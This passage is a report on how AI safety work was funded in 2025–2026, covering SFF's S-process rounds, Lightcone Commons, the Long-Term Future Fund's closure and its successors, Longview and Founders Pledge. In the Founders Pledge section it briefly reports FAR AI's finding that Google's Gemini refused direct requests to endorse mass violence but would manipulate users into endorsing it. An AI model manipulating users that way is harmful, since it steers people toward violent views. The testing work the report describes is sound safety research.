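| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.9M |
| 2026, main round only | $14M–$28M | $63.1M |

The totals are not strictly comparable. In the early years, SFF reported the money it had distributed, but it later reported the amount it expected to distribute. The 2025 figure includes the overpaid speculation grants, and the 2026 figure counts recommendations. The 2023 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose results Tallinn asked SFF to include. The 2024 total includes $4.1 million from a special round on controls built into AI chips.

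SFF has nevertheless exceeded the top of its own estimate in almost every year, so applicants who rely on the published estimates will usually expect too little money. In 2026, Tallinn's $34.1 million alone exceeded the top of the estimate. Moskovitz, who had not yet been named as a funder when SFF invited applications, added $29.03 million.

Most of the money now goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the websites of the 89 organisations on that year's list to assign each to one or two causes, and found that 86% of the funding went to AI and 7% to biological risks. A website is a rough guide to how an organisation will spend a grant, but so many of the organisations work on AI that a stricter count would probably give a similar result. Grants outside AI in 2025 included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and $30,000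 for a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

The AI share may be lower in 2026 because SFF is running three extra rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and technologies for improving the human body and mind. It estimated $2 million to $4 million for each and planned to announce the results by the end of November.

### The case for competing advisers

A donor who sets up a foundation has to trust its staff, and may find it hard to tell when they are wrong. Oliver Habryka, whose team at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the S-process software, thinks this is because colleagues share a reputation, which makes it easy for them to protect one another and present a united front to the donor. S-process recommenders have different worldviews and compete for the donor's trust, so they have reasons to criticise each other's choices in front of him.

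Zach, a Main Track Recommender in 2026, pointed out in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026) that people who compete for a donor's favour will also tell him what he wants to hear. The temptation may be even greater than at a foundation, since the donor watches the competition more closely. Habryka's point about criticism was a response to this objection. It is a good answer where two Recommenders know a field well enough to catch each other's mistakes, but it helps less with projects that only one of them understands, which are the projects the S-process makes easiest to fund.

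In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues for this approach by describing what wealthy donors do without it. Many give to large, respectable organisations that are easy to understand. Others give through cautious grantmakers who all make similar mistakes. Both groups miss small or strange opportunities, and the money often stays unspent for years. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, expects a great deal of new money from people who sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

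Funding whatever one person loves has an obvious danger when a project could do harm. Suppose that twelve evaluators each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

One recommender acting alone can make a mistake that a majority would almost never make together. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, is why some funders insist on agreement before they act. Zach accepts that an S-process can guard against it to some extent, because recommenders can warn each other during the discussions and Tallinn can cut a grant at the end. Zach also acknowledges that the usual alternative, a bureaucracy, tends to become conservative and to see everything from one point of view.

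The curves also show what the panel would do with more money. After the 2025 round, SFF used the software to calculate how another $5 million and another $15 million would be divided, and published the results for other donors. In the larger scenario, METR would have received an extra $1.21 million, more than twice what the round had recommended for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) acknowledges that the larger scenario required some guesswork, because Tallinn's own curves covered only the first $5 million. SFF divided the rest among the Recommenders in the proportions he had already chosen.

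### Complaints from the Recommenders

Zach wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) about his experience of the 2026 round while it was still under way. SFF had told the Recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. One task was to score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or roughly 20 seconds each, by how much they wanted to investigate them. Zach thinks he did not read a single application in full, and says his colleagues often relied on AI-written summaries. The software was buggy and sometimes deleted his changes.

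The head of SFC replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but had to form an opinion on only 50. The head also said recommenders could divide the proposals among themselves, which Zach had said the system barely allowed. SFC found one note in its records that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost part of their text, and offered to restore them. The head conceded that SFC's software sometimes has bugs.

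Mowshowitz found Zach's criticisms valid. He has regularly spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that, and still felt short of time in 2026 even though he already knew many of the applicants. He thought there were too many applications to keep in mind and that the process "was clearly breaking down". If all twelve Recommenders had kept to 30 hours, they would have allocated about $175,000 per person-hour.

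Inexperience makes the shortage of time worse. According to Zach, most of the Recommenders had never done the job before, and some drew curves that did not match their opinions. One had assigned no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and changed several curves after Zach objected. Another participant, who thought this might refer to them, said the limit had made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall. Matching pledges caused particular trouble because SFF explained the details only at the end. Zach suspects that several people left the settings at their default values.

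He also thinks that Recommenders pay too little attention to what other funders will do. Good Ventures is often happy to cover an organisation's whole budget, and would rather other donors support projects that it cannot or will not fund. The software does not make this information prominent, so Recommenders can easily miss it.

Applicants have also complained that the form is long and that decisions came five months after the deadline. SFC answered that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take attention from the serious ones. It also said that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May alone. A researcher used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where an application can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier.

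Awards can also change sharply from one year to the next. These are some of the largest swings between 2024 and 2025:

| Organisation | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $128,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
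| MATS | $639,000 | $289,000 |

Total recommendations rose by about 80% between the two rounds, which explains a small part of the increases and none of the cuts. The organisations' plans and needs may also have changed. The judges did change, and none of the Main Track Recommenders who made their names public in 2024 appears among those named in 2025. A change of judges explains MIRI's result less clearly, because Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on the three-person Freedom Track in both years. They may have changed their minds, the third member may have been the one who favoured MIRI, or the new bonus for matching pledges may have made the difference.

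A charity cannot easily rely on such grants to hire people. SFF tells applicants that past success does not guarantee another recommendation and that new Recommenders may see things differently. Zach does not consider this unpredictability a serious fault, because SFF provides only a small part of the field's money. That reasoning holds for the field as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a small organisation that Coefficient Giving will not support.

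Zach also criticises the changing panels because they leave nobody at SFF responsible for following an organisation from year to year, advising it, or telling it what would lead to another grant. A commenter thought he had exaggerated. Between three and six Recommenders typically return, and the Speculators and SFC's staff stay on. Scott Alexander, for example, was a Recommender in 2024 and announced in *Open Thread 428* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he would evaluate grants for SFF again in 2026.

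The objection that temporary evaluators cannot create projects is harder to answer. A foundation can decide that something should exist, look for a founder and promise to pay, but a Recommender who serves for three months has no budget to promise. Speculators can do some of this, but one person who has tried it in biology found Speculators' budgets too small for projects that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2024, SFF announced a separate Initiative Committee to make grants without waiting for applications. These grants do not go through the S-process, so SFF seems to have accepted that the method needs a supplement.

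The most contentious issue in 2026 was which projects SFF would allow into the round. SFF had introduced eligibility rules meant to keep it from funding many projects that it classed as advocacy. Zach called the rules confusing and said they wasted evaluators' time, left several groups unsure whether they were eligible, and might cause SFF to miss good grants. Another Recommender wanted to write about what had worried them most in the round, but held back because SFF had suggested waiting for a final policy in September. SFC did not mention the advocacy rules in its point-by-point reply.

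Some restriction may be sensible because the law limits lobbying by charities. But applicants need to know the rules before filling in a long form, and Recommenders need to know them before studying an application. Who sets the rules also matters. The S-process is supposed to let one enthusiastic evaluator prevail over everyone else's doubts, but an eligibility rule can exclude a project before any evaluator can argue for it.

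Even so, Zach, one of the two Recommenders who published criticisms, called the decisions moderately good and guessed that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz, the other, still views the process positively and would have been glad to see his choices receive far more money than the round had available.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to make the S-process available to many funders at once. Individuals, foundations and other funds can join without committing money in advance. Each funder ranks the evaluators, ranks projects directly, or does both. Habryka listed Tallinn, Moskovitz and two pooled funds among the funders for the first round.

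With several funders, the software needs a rule for sharing costs. When two of them want to support the same project, they pay in proportion to their total budgets, up to the point where one of them wants to stop. Suppose that the first funder has $3 million to give and would support a project up to $100,000, while the second has $1 million and would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one:

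First funder: ¾ × $100,000 = $75,000

Second funder: ¼ × $100,000 + $50,000 = $75,000

The project receives $150,000. Without the rule, each funder might have waited for the other to pay, or both might have sent the full amount.

A funder could still cheat by hiding its interest. If the second funder left the project off its list, it would save $25,000 and the first would pay the whole $100,000, but the project would lose the last $50,000. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks others would notice. Before the round ends, all funders can see how the costs would be divided, and each may respond when another changes its plans. The round closes only when everyone approves. A funder that then fails to pay within two months may never take part again.

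The platform charges a fee of 5% on top of each grant, with lower rates for very large donors. The fee consists of 3% for software, legal checks and payments, and 2% for the evaluators whose advice the funder followed. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, which makes the necessary time easier to justify. The payment also gives evaluators a financial reason to win over funders, which strengthens the incentive that worried Zach.

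Habryka changed several features that Recommenders had complained about. Funders now make decisions every three months, and the application has four required sections. Evaluators may ignore subjects they do not know, and nobody has to attend meetings. There are no separate tracks, and a project no longer needs a speculation grant to get equal treatment. Matching pledges receive no automatic bonus, so evaluators have to judge whether a pledge would really bring in more money.

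He kept a version of the quick grant. A funder can give a grantor a budget for immediate grants, and if the next round also supports a project the grantor has funded, that round's allocation first refills the budget. For example, if a grantor has already paid a project $10,000 and the round allocates it $30,000, the grantor gets $10,000 back and the project receives the other $20,000. A grantor with good judgement can therefore reuse the same money, while one who backs unpopular projects will run out.

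On Lightcone Commons, evaluators and funders can argue against each other's grants but cannot veto them. This protects unusual projects, but it gives the platform fewer defences against the unilateralist's curse than SFF, where Tallinn could review the whole list of grants and intervene.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around 22 October 2026. Manifund's table of 1 November gives the platform's total for the year as $45 million. Nearly all of that would have to come from the first round and any quick grants, because the second round will not finish until January 2027. This suggests that funders brought considerably more money than Habryka had expected.

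Early praise for the platform should be discounted somewhat, because Zach was optimistic about it before it opened and Mowshowitz is one of its paid evaluators. One of Mowshowitz's readers said Lightcone Infrastructure often seems close to bankruptcy and was puzzled that it coordinates other people's giving. Lightcone has depended on the donors it now serves, and SFF recommended $1.311 million for it in 2025. If those donors stopped funding Lightcone, the loss would affect every funder and applicant on the platform.

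## Small grants to individuals and new projects: the Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

Until Lightcone Commons opened, people with an untested idea and no organisation often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which put much of its last money into Lightcone's first round. The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. From 2017 to 2026, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

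### The case for small early grants

Someone who wants to leave a secure job and start a project usually has to spend months raising money without knowing whether anyone will fund it. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot goes ahead, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which asks donors to support the LTFF's successor. Unlike an established organisation, a new project that misses out on $25,000 may have nothing else to cut.

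Large funders seldom make small grants. Checking a $25,000 proposal from a stranger may take almost as long as checking a $1 million proposal from a known organisation, so a funder with a lot to give away gets more done by funding the larger one. In *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the new platform grantmaking.ai described smaller AI safety grants as the ones that get the least attention. Its round drew 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million covered only 33, at an average of about $30,000 each, according to Manifund.

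Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, also offered some funding to individuals. Its *Career development and transition funding* offered to pay, for example, for a management consultant to spend three months exploring work on catastrophic risks, or for a professor to spend a sabbatical year on AI safety. Coefficient Giving handed this programme to BlueDot Impact in September 2026.

Most grants to untested projects achieve little, so the case for them depends on a few large successes. Suppose that a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000. Ninety achieve nothing, nine produce work worth $100,000 each, and one starts an organisation worth $10 million to the field:

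90 × $0 + 9 × $100,000 + 1 × $10 million = $10.9 million

The fund spent $5 million, so it more than doubled the value of its money. Without the one big success, it would have got back only $900,000.

Nobody knows how common such successes are. In this example, the fund breaks even if about one grant in 240 succeeds on that scale. Luck also matters a lot for a small fund. Even if one grant in 100 is a big success, a fund that makes 20 grants has an 82% chance of having none. With 263 grants, the number the LTFF made in its busiest year on record, the chance falls to 7%.

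The fund also cannot take full credit for the winner if another funder might have backed it. If the chance of that was 60%, the fund can claim only $4 million of the $10 million, and its total of $4.9 million no longer covers its costs. The example assumes that failed projects do no harm. A project that spreads dangerous knowledge could do far more damage than its grant was worth, and one such mistake might cancel out the big success.

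### How the LTFF made decisions

The LTFF relied on part-time managers whose main jobs were the kind of work they funded, such as research, policy or running organisations. *Long Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, from December 2020, names five volunteers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Donors could give any amount to the fund, and anyone could apply for a grant.

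In early 2019, the managers accepted applications for about a month, then reopened the form for two more weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They chose grants through a mixture of independent votes and discussion, as *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) describes, and CEA checked each recommendation before paying.

Later, the fund assigned each application to one manager, who investigated it and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. That threshold had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5, but by the time of *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* it had risen to 2.9. A proposal with scores of 5, 2 and 1 would average 2.67, enough to pass the old threshold but not the new one. Under the S-process, the manager who gave it a 5 could have funded it alone.

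Managers based their scores mostly on judgement. Caleb Parikh, who later led the fund, guessed in 2023 that managers made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Managers also compared proposals with the weakest grant the fund would still make. If a proposal cost three times as much as that grant, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three such grants.

The fund's grantmaking grew quickly. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* by Bergal, who chaired the fund.

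### A forecasting website, a training programme and a workshop

In February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to three software engineers to build Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager who evaluated the proposal, supported it mainly because of the team, since he thought the field had few good groups of programmers. By June 2023 he was less sure about the grant's value, partly because money had become much scarcer. That year one of the three engineers, Austin Chen, started another funder, Manifund, which may be the grant's most important result. Manifold became a company but still raises grants, and in November 2026 it announced $275,000 from funders on Lightcone Commons.

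MATS received $316,000 in June 2022 for an eight-week mentoring programme. At the time, most mentoring in alignment research depended on cold emails or chance meetings at conferences. The programme had many more qualified applicants than places, and has since become one of the best-known ways into the field. It is plausibly the kind of rare success that justifies a fund's other grants, although other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have also supported it.

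The fund also paid $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, where the London company Conjecture planned to bring together about 40 people, half of them Japanese AI researchers. Parikh liked the idea because almost nobody had tried to interest leading Asian researchers in AI safety. But he had some concerns about Conjecture, and he knew that a company with flexible money can ask a funder to pay for its most attractive project and spend the savings on something less useful. He estimated that these problems made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it could have been, but he still approved it. Some of the Japanese participants later considered starting an alignment organisation.

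### Paying people to work alone

Many LTFF grants paid stipends to independent alignment researchers, who have no employer for that work. Some grants also covered computing, travel, equipment or office space.

In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list grants from January 2022 to April 2023, including more than 20 six-month stipends for individuals. Most of these stipends were between $15,000 and $50,000. The smallest included $6,000 for a researcher who also planned to start a group in Buenos Aires, and the largest was $70,000. Several full-year stipends were around $100,000.

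Managers often started from about 70% of what a person would earn for similar work in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 a year would get about $52,500 for six months. When a reader asked why the fund did not use academic salaries instead, one answer was that professors also get prestige and tenure, which a grant cannot provide.

The stipend has to cover more than a salary does. Independent researchers usually pay for their own health insurance and handle their own taxes. Habryka thought the self-employed should generally earn 20% to 40% more for this reason. Independent researchers also lack a manager, nearby colleagues, and staff who can order equipment or fix a computing cluster. When the six months end, they need another grant or a job.

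The strongest argument for independence is that a good researcher may be right when potential employers are wrong. Habryka disagreed with much of Alexander Turner's research on how AI systems come to seek power and how their values form. But Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected, so the LTFF funded him repeatedly, from $30,000 in 2020 to $220,000 for a full year in 2023. Habryka considered these among the fund's best recent grants. An employer with the same doubts would probably have asked Turner to work on something else.

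This reasoning is harder to apply when the funder cannot judge the work. The LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Her mathematical approach to alignment was so technical that Habryka had not found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied on references and on the understanding she had shown in other discussions.

Most people probably do better at an organisation than working independently. Thomas Larsen, another LTFF manager, thought so when he evaluated Joseph Bloom, who wanted to study the inner workings of a small AI system trained by trial and error. Larsen advised him to apply for jobs at safety organisations, where he thought people generally get more done. But these jobs were very competitive, and Larsen would rather pay Bloom $50,000 for six months of independent work than lose a promising researcher.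 Bloom later raised more money elsewhere.

Larsen's reasoning explains why funding independent work can make sense even if organisations are more productive. A rejected applicant may otherwise leave the field. A short stipend can keep them in it and let them produce results to show a future employer, but living from grant to grant for years is a poor substitute for a job. In 2023, Parikh could cite only light internal checks on whether people funded for training went on to do useful work.

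### Short of money, then short of grants

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost a major source of money. The LTFF raised its funding threshold at the end of that year. Under the new threshold, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made in 2022.

Applications kept increasing, from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023, the fund had $992,871 in reserve, enough for about a month at its recent rate of spending, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that passed its threshold. At least one applicant heard nothing for four months, despite sending two emails. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails.

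The LTFF also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, the donor it was supposed to complement. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Bergal worked there while she chaired the fund. To help the LTFF become more independent, Open Philanthropy offered two dollars for every dollar from small donors over six months, up to a total of $3.5 million. But if the appeal succeeded, the share of the fund's money coming from Open Philanthropy would at first increase.

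The fund became much more selective. It accepted 37.4% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023 but only 19.3% over the next 11 months, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). It paid out $5.36 million in those 11 months.

In 2025, the LTFF made only 20 recorded grants, worth $1.16 million, down from 100 to 200 a year through 2024. EA Funds' separate payout chart shows the same figures for 2025, which suggests the drop is not just a gap in the fund's public database, although Manifund found that the database leaves out about 120 older grants. The managers probably had too little time to make more grants. A lack of money doesn't fully explain the drop, because the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, more than three times what it had given away in 2025.

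### Why the managers closed it

Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026. He wrote that few others were making AI safety grants when the LTFF started, but several funders now have large programmes for research, policy and career changes. He and his colleagues also had other useful things to do, such as Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons.

The part-time model itself had become a problem. Parikh thought that people working in the field understand it more deeply than full-time grantmakers do, and that this understanding is scarcer than time for evaluation. But he accepted that full-time staff are much better at processing hundreds of small applications and arranging the payments.

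He also gave legal reasons. A charity that pays an individual has to show that the money serves a charitable purpose and does not simply enrich the recipient. This is easier when the recipient is another charity. The LTFF's lawyers had already asked it to publish explanations of its stipends and eligibility rules in 2023. Most of its grants caused no difficulty, but an unusual number of Parikh's favourites did, such as grants to individuals, companies, and projects close to policy and advocacy. These took a lot of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. Over time, he found that he was limiting the grants he considered to those CEA could comfortably handle.

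Parikh considered this a reasonable choice for CEA but did not want to keep working that way himself. The LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and he thought their successors should earn their own reputation, so he did not hand the name to a new team.

### Three replacements

EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund on the same day with about $900,000 of the LTFF's money. BlueDot was already making many small grants. In September, Jan Beckers launched a third option, the GTR AI Safety Fund, in Berlin. The table combines the programmes' own figures with those Manifund published on 1 November 2026.

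| Programme | Grant size | Speed | How people apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Open form for individuals and new projects |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | 15-minute form |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 12 days | 45-minute form for people going full-time |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks | 45-minute form for new projects and organisations |
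| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First response within 21 days | Proposal of 1–3 pages and a CV, or a nomination |

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest to the LTFF in size and scope, but it works differently. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads it full-time, and Parikh advises him. Lundin thinks the field has many programmes to train people but too few organisations to employ them, so he wants to make it easier to start new organisations. Starting them matters more if employees of AI companies soon give away large sums, because new organisations need time to grow before they can use the money.

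Lundin's case for new funders seems to conflict with Parikh's remark that many other funders have arrived. Both can be right if the newcomers mostly fund people changing careers and fewer pay for an organisation's first months. It is too early to judge the Transformative AI Fund's own choices. None of its grants had appeared in the public database by 1 November, although EA Funds had not yet added that quarter's grants for any of its funds. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had not evaluated the fund either, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

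BlueDot makes far more grants than the LTFF ever did. Its rapid grants began in 2024 as small reimbursements for participants and facilitators on its courses, covering expenses such as computing but not their own time. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* announced a new limit of $10,000 and a broader scope. BlueDot has since doubled that limit, started paying living costs, and opened the grants to people who have never taken a course.

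By late November 2026, BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 rapid grants, an average of about $3,200, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. In the second half of October, it made about six grants a day. That pace leaves little time to study each application, but for grants this small, a careful investigation might cost more than the mistakes it prevents. BlueDot asks applicants for a worthwhile direction, evidence that they can make progress, and a clear role for the money, according to its *Rapid Grants*.

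Mistakes cost more in the career transition programme, where 84 grants averaged about $63,000. According to *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot asks applicants what the grant would change, such as letting them start sooner or work full-time, but does not require them to show that they could not change careers without it. This question is easier to answer honestly, but it means that some grants will go to people who would have changed careers anyway. On an earlier version of the programme's page, BlueDot also promised regular advice, introductions and contact with others making the same change. This gives newcomers some of the support that LTFF stipends lacked.

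BlueDot makes grants quickly, but it cannot send money to China, India or 21 other countries, which excludes many people with the technical skills it wants. It has also taken over Coefficient's career programme with a grant from Coefficient, so many of its applicants still indirectly depend on the largest donor.

Beckers funds the GTR AI Safety Fund, and his foundation aims to find ambitious people early and support them in whatever way suits them. Support can range from a little money for computing to several years of help with building an organisation, with strategic advice and introductions. Since 2023 the foundation has supported groups including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Safe AI Germany, according to GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). The foundation can fund only nonprofit projects, but Beckers'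 family office may invest in companies that would substantially reduce the risks, which avoids one of the legal problems that wore Parikh down.

Someone in Turner's position, who needs another year of support and has no plans to start an organisation, does not fit easily into programmes designed for newcomers and new projects. GTR may be the best match because it accepts individuals at any career stage.

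## Advisers and pooled funds for wealthy donors: Longview, Founders Pledge and others

The Long-Term Future Fund took donations of any size and chose the grants itself. People who give away millions often want more say, so they use a donor adviser, an organisation that finds and investigates grants but leaves the final decision to the donor. The main independent adviser on AI safety is Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018. It also works on nuclear weapons policy.

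### From the first call to the grant

In the first conversation, Longview mostly asks donors about their interests and whether their country or industry makes some grants a better fit than others. Donors new to the subject can attend briefings and meet experts, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About*. Those who already accept the case for AI safety can go straight to the current recommendations.

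According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, the organization's grantmakers draw up a longlist of projects from their own research and contacts, then investigate the most promising in two stages. In the first, they ask what would happen without the grant, how competent the key people are, why the project might fail and what harm it could do. In the second, they settle the open questions, set the budget and write down concrete predictions. Longview recommends a grant if at least two staff members consider it exceptional.

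The donor receives a written report that includes the best case against the grant, numerical forecasts and a plan for monitoring the results. If the donor agrees, Longview's staff check the recipient's governance and legal registration, and the donor pays, often through a foundation. The staff later check in with the recipient and consider whether they would make the same grant again.

Donors who do not want to judge each grant can give to a fund and let Longview choose. The three arrangements differ in who decides and who sees the reasoning:

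| Arrangement | Who decides | Minimum | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full advice | The donor | $1 million a year | The donor |
| Private fund | Longview's grantmakers | $100,000 | Donors, and possible donors who ask |
| Public fund, now closing | Longview's grantmakers | None | Everyone |

In 2025 Longview added a more limited service for people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already know the subject. They get Longview's top recommendations and access to the private fund, but not the education and tailored strategy that larger donors receive.

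Longview does not charge donors for any of this. Much of the money for its staff and offices has come from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records a grant of $15.2 million for operating costs, and a later Open Philanthropy list puts the grant at almost $16 million.

### Longview's funds and totals

Longview's main private fund for AI, the Frontier AI Fund, started in December 2024. In its first nine months it raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each, according to an early version of Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The money went to research, training, communications and advocacy. Longview sends the list of grants only to donors, so the clearest public examples of its choices come from its smaller public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund.

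The public fund's largest grant in 2024 was $733,000 for six European civil society organisations working on the EU's AI Act, a broad law that includes safety duties for the most capable models. Longview called it emergency support. The grant made up more than half of the roughly $1.3 million in new grants the fund listed that year. Timing matters for this work because money that arrives after the EU has settled the rules cannot influence them. The grant also supported advocacy in Brussels, where Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the need for other donors.

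Longview has also run a project itself. Open Philanthropy gave it €720,000 (about $770,000 at the time) to work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on policies that could reduce existential risks from AI. Longview was spending the largest donor's money here, which is not obvious from its totals for advised giving.

Those totals have risen with each account. In November 2025 Longview Philanthropy reported directing over $50 million that year. A staff member later put the total at more than $60 million, over twice the 2024 amount. Longview's *People Operations Associate* (2026), a job advertisement, specifies that more than $60 million went to AI safety. Another advertisement, Longview's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, puts the 2025 total for all causes above $70 million. The figures are compatible if AI received about four-fifths of the money.

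It is unclear how much of Longview's $200 million target for 2026 is for AI. One advertisement says reaching it would make Longview the second-largest funder in AI safety, but the other gives it as a target for the whole organisation, whose work also covers nuclear weapons. The AI share may therefore be lower than the $200 million in Manifund's table.

An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin noted that the lifetime total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, which is some evidence of progress. Part of the rise was probably a late update to the site, because Longview was already claiming more than $166 million in April. The remaining $100 million would put it roughly on course for its target.

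The public fund opened in August 2022 and granted just over $3.5 million in four years, less than 2% of what Longview hoped to move in 2026 alone. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund for several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. Giving What We Can had rated the fund highly in 2023, so doubts about the grants do not seem to have been the reason.

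### Founders Pledge and rival powers

Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs before they are rich. They promise to give away part of what they personally earn if they sell their company. Suppose that a founder owns 20% of a company, pledges 5% of her proceeds and sells the company for $50 million:

5% × 20% × $50 million = $500,000

If a founder's company fails, she has no proceeds to give. Founders Pledge researches charities for its members and also runs funds that anyone can support. It says it has moved over $323 million in ten years, much of it to causes such as climate change and global health.

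On AI, Founders Pledge's researchers recommend making society more resilient, strengthening governments, coordinating the major powers and supporting technical safety research. Few other funders in the field give coordination between the major powers so much weight. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* treats this cooperation as a precondition for getting through the arrival of transformative technology safely. A government that believes its rival is racing ahead on AI has little reason to slow down, and military systems that act quickly leave less time to correct a misunderstanding.

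Founders Pledge funds Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between retired officials and experts from rival countries that can continue when official relations break down. It also supports confidence-building measures for military AI, steps that make one side's behaviour easier for the other to interpret. It estimates that all philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on backchannel talks involving the United States, so a modest grant can make a noticeable difference.

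Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund made ten grants worth $1.68 million in 2025, according to the organization's *2025 Impact Report*. Six, worth about $930,000, paid for diplomatic dialogues. One grant of $250,000 went to the Center for a New American Security for talks between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The three Asian economies control much of the manufacturing and equipment behind advanced AI chips, but they had no regular forum for discussing the risks. The agenda covers export controls, safety standards, cyberattacks and the use of AI to make biological weapons.

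The fund's largest grant that year, $400,000, was for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started, including how AI agents might affect negotiations. Founders Pledge had identified the subject in its own research and developed the proposal with the nuclear expert Jeffrey Lewis, so a fund that waits for applications would probably not have received it.

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge turned more towards testing AI models. Its largest frontier AI grant was $500,000 to FAR AI, which had studied whether models would try to persuade people to accept harmful ideas. FAR AI found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would manipulate a user into endorsing it. After FAR AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

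The grant pays for similar tests for the EU AI Office, which was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The change at Google is a more concrete result than most safety grantees can show. Because it came before this grant, it is a reason to trust the team but not evidence of what the new money achieved.

Founders Pledge looks for what it calls high-leverage, hits-based opportunities, often in policy, according to Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*. It considers how little money a subject receives and whether a first grant might attract other funders. For example, it helped create a project on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences, and the project has since found more funders.

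The 2025 report describes what the grants buy, such as about 14 news stories and a year's salary for a journalist, but it does not estimate how much any grant reduced risk. For diplomacy, such an estimate would be mostly guesswork, since nobody can observe whether a conversation prevented a war. Without estimates, though, donors have little basis for comparing a dialogue with a set of tests that costs the same.

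Founders Pledge also says it moves faster than the largest funders, which may be true of individual grants, but the fund as a whole has spent slowly. It received $8.25 million in 2025, granted about a fifth of that and had $7.46 million available in early December. Much of the money had arrived late in the year, and the fund expected to spend most of it in the following quarters. The five AI grants in the first half of 2026 used just under $1 million of it, although grants for other risks would add to the fund's total spending.

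### Astralis, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund

Three other funders give privately without offering the full service of an adviser. The table uses Manifund's figures from 1 November 2026.

| | Astralis Foundation | Macroscopic | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Safety work and cooperation in Asia and Europe | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare | Urgent gaps of any kind |
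| Source of money | More than a dozen donors | Its own funds | Several donors |
| Method | Large grants from a pooled fund | Grants and investments | Quick grants chosen by one person |
| Typical size | About $2 million on average | $100,000–$15 million | About $100,000 on Manifund |

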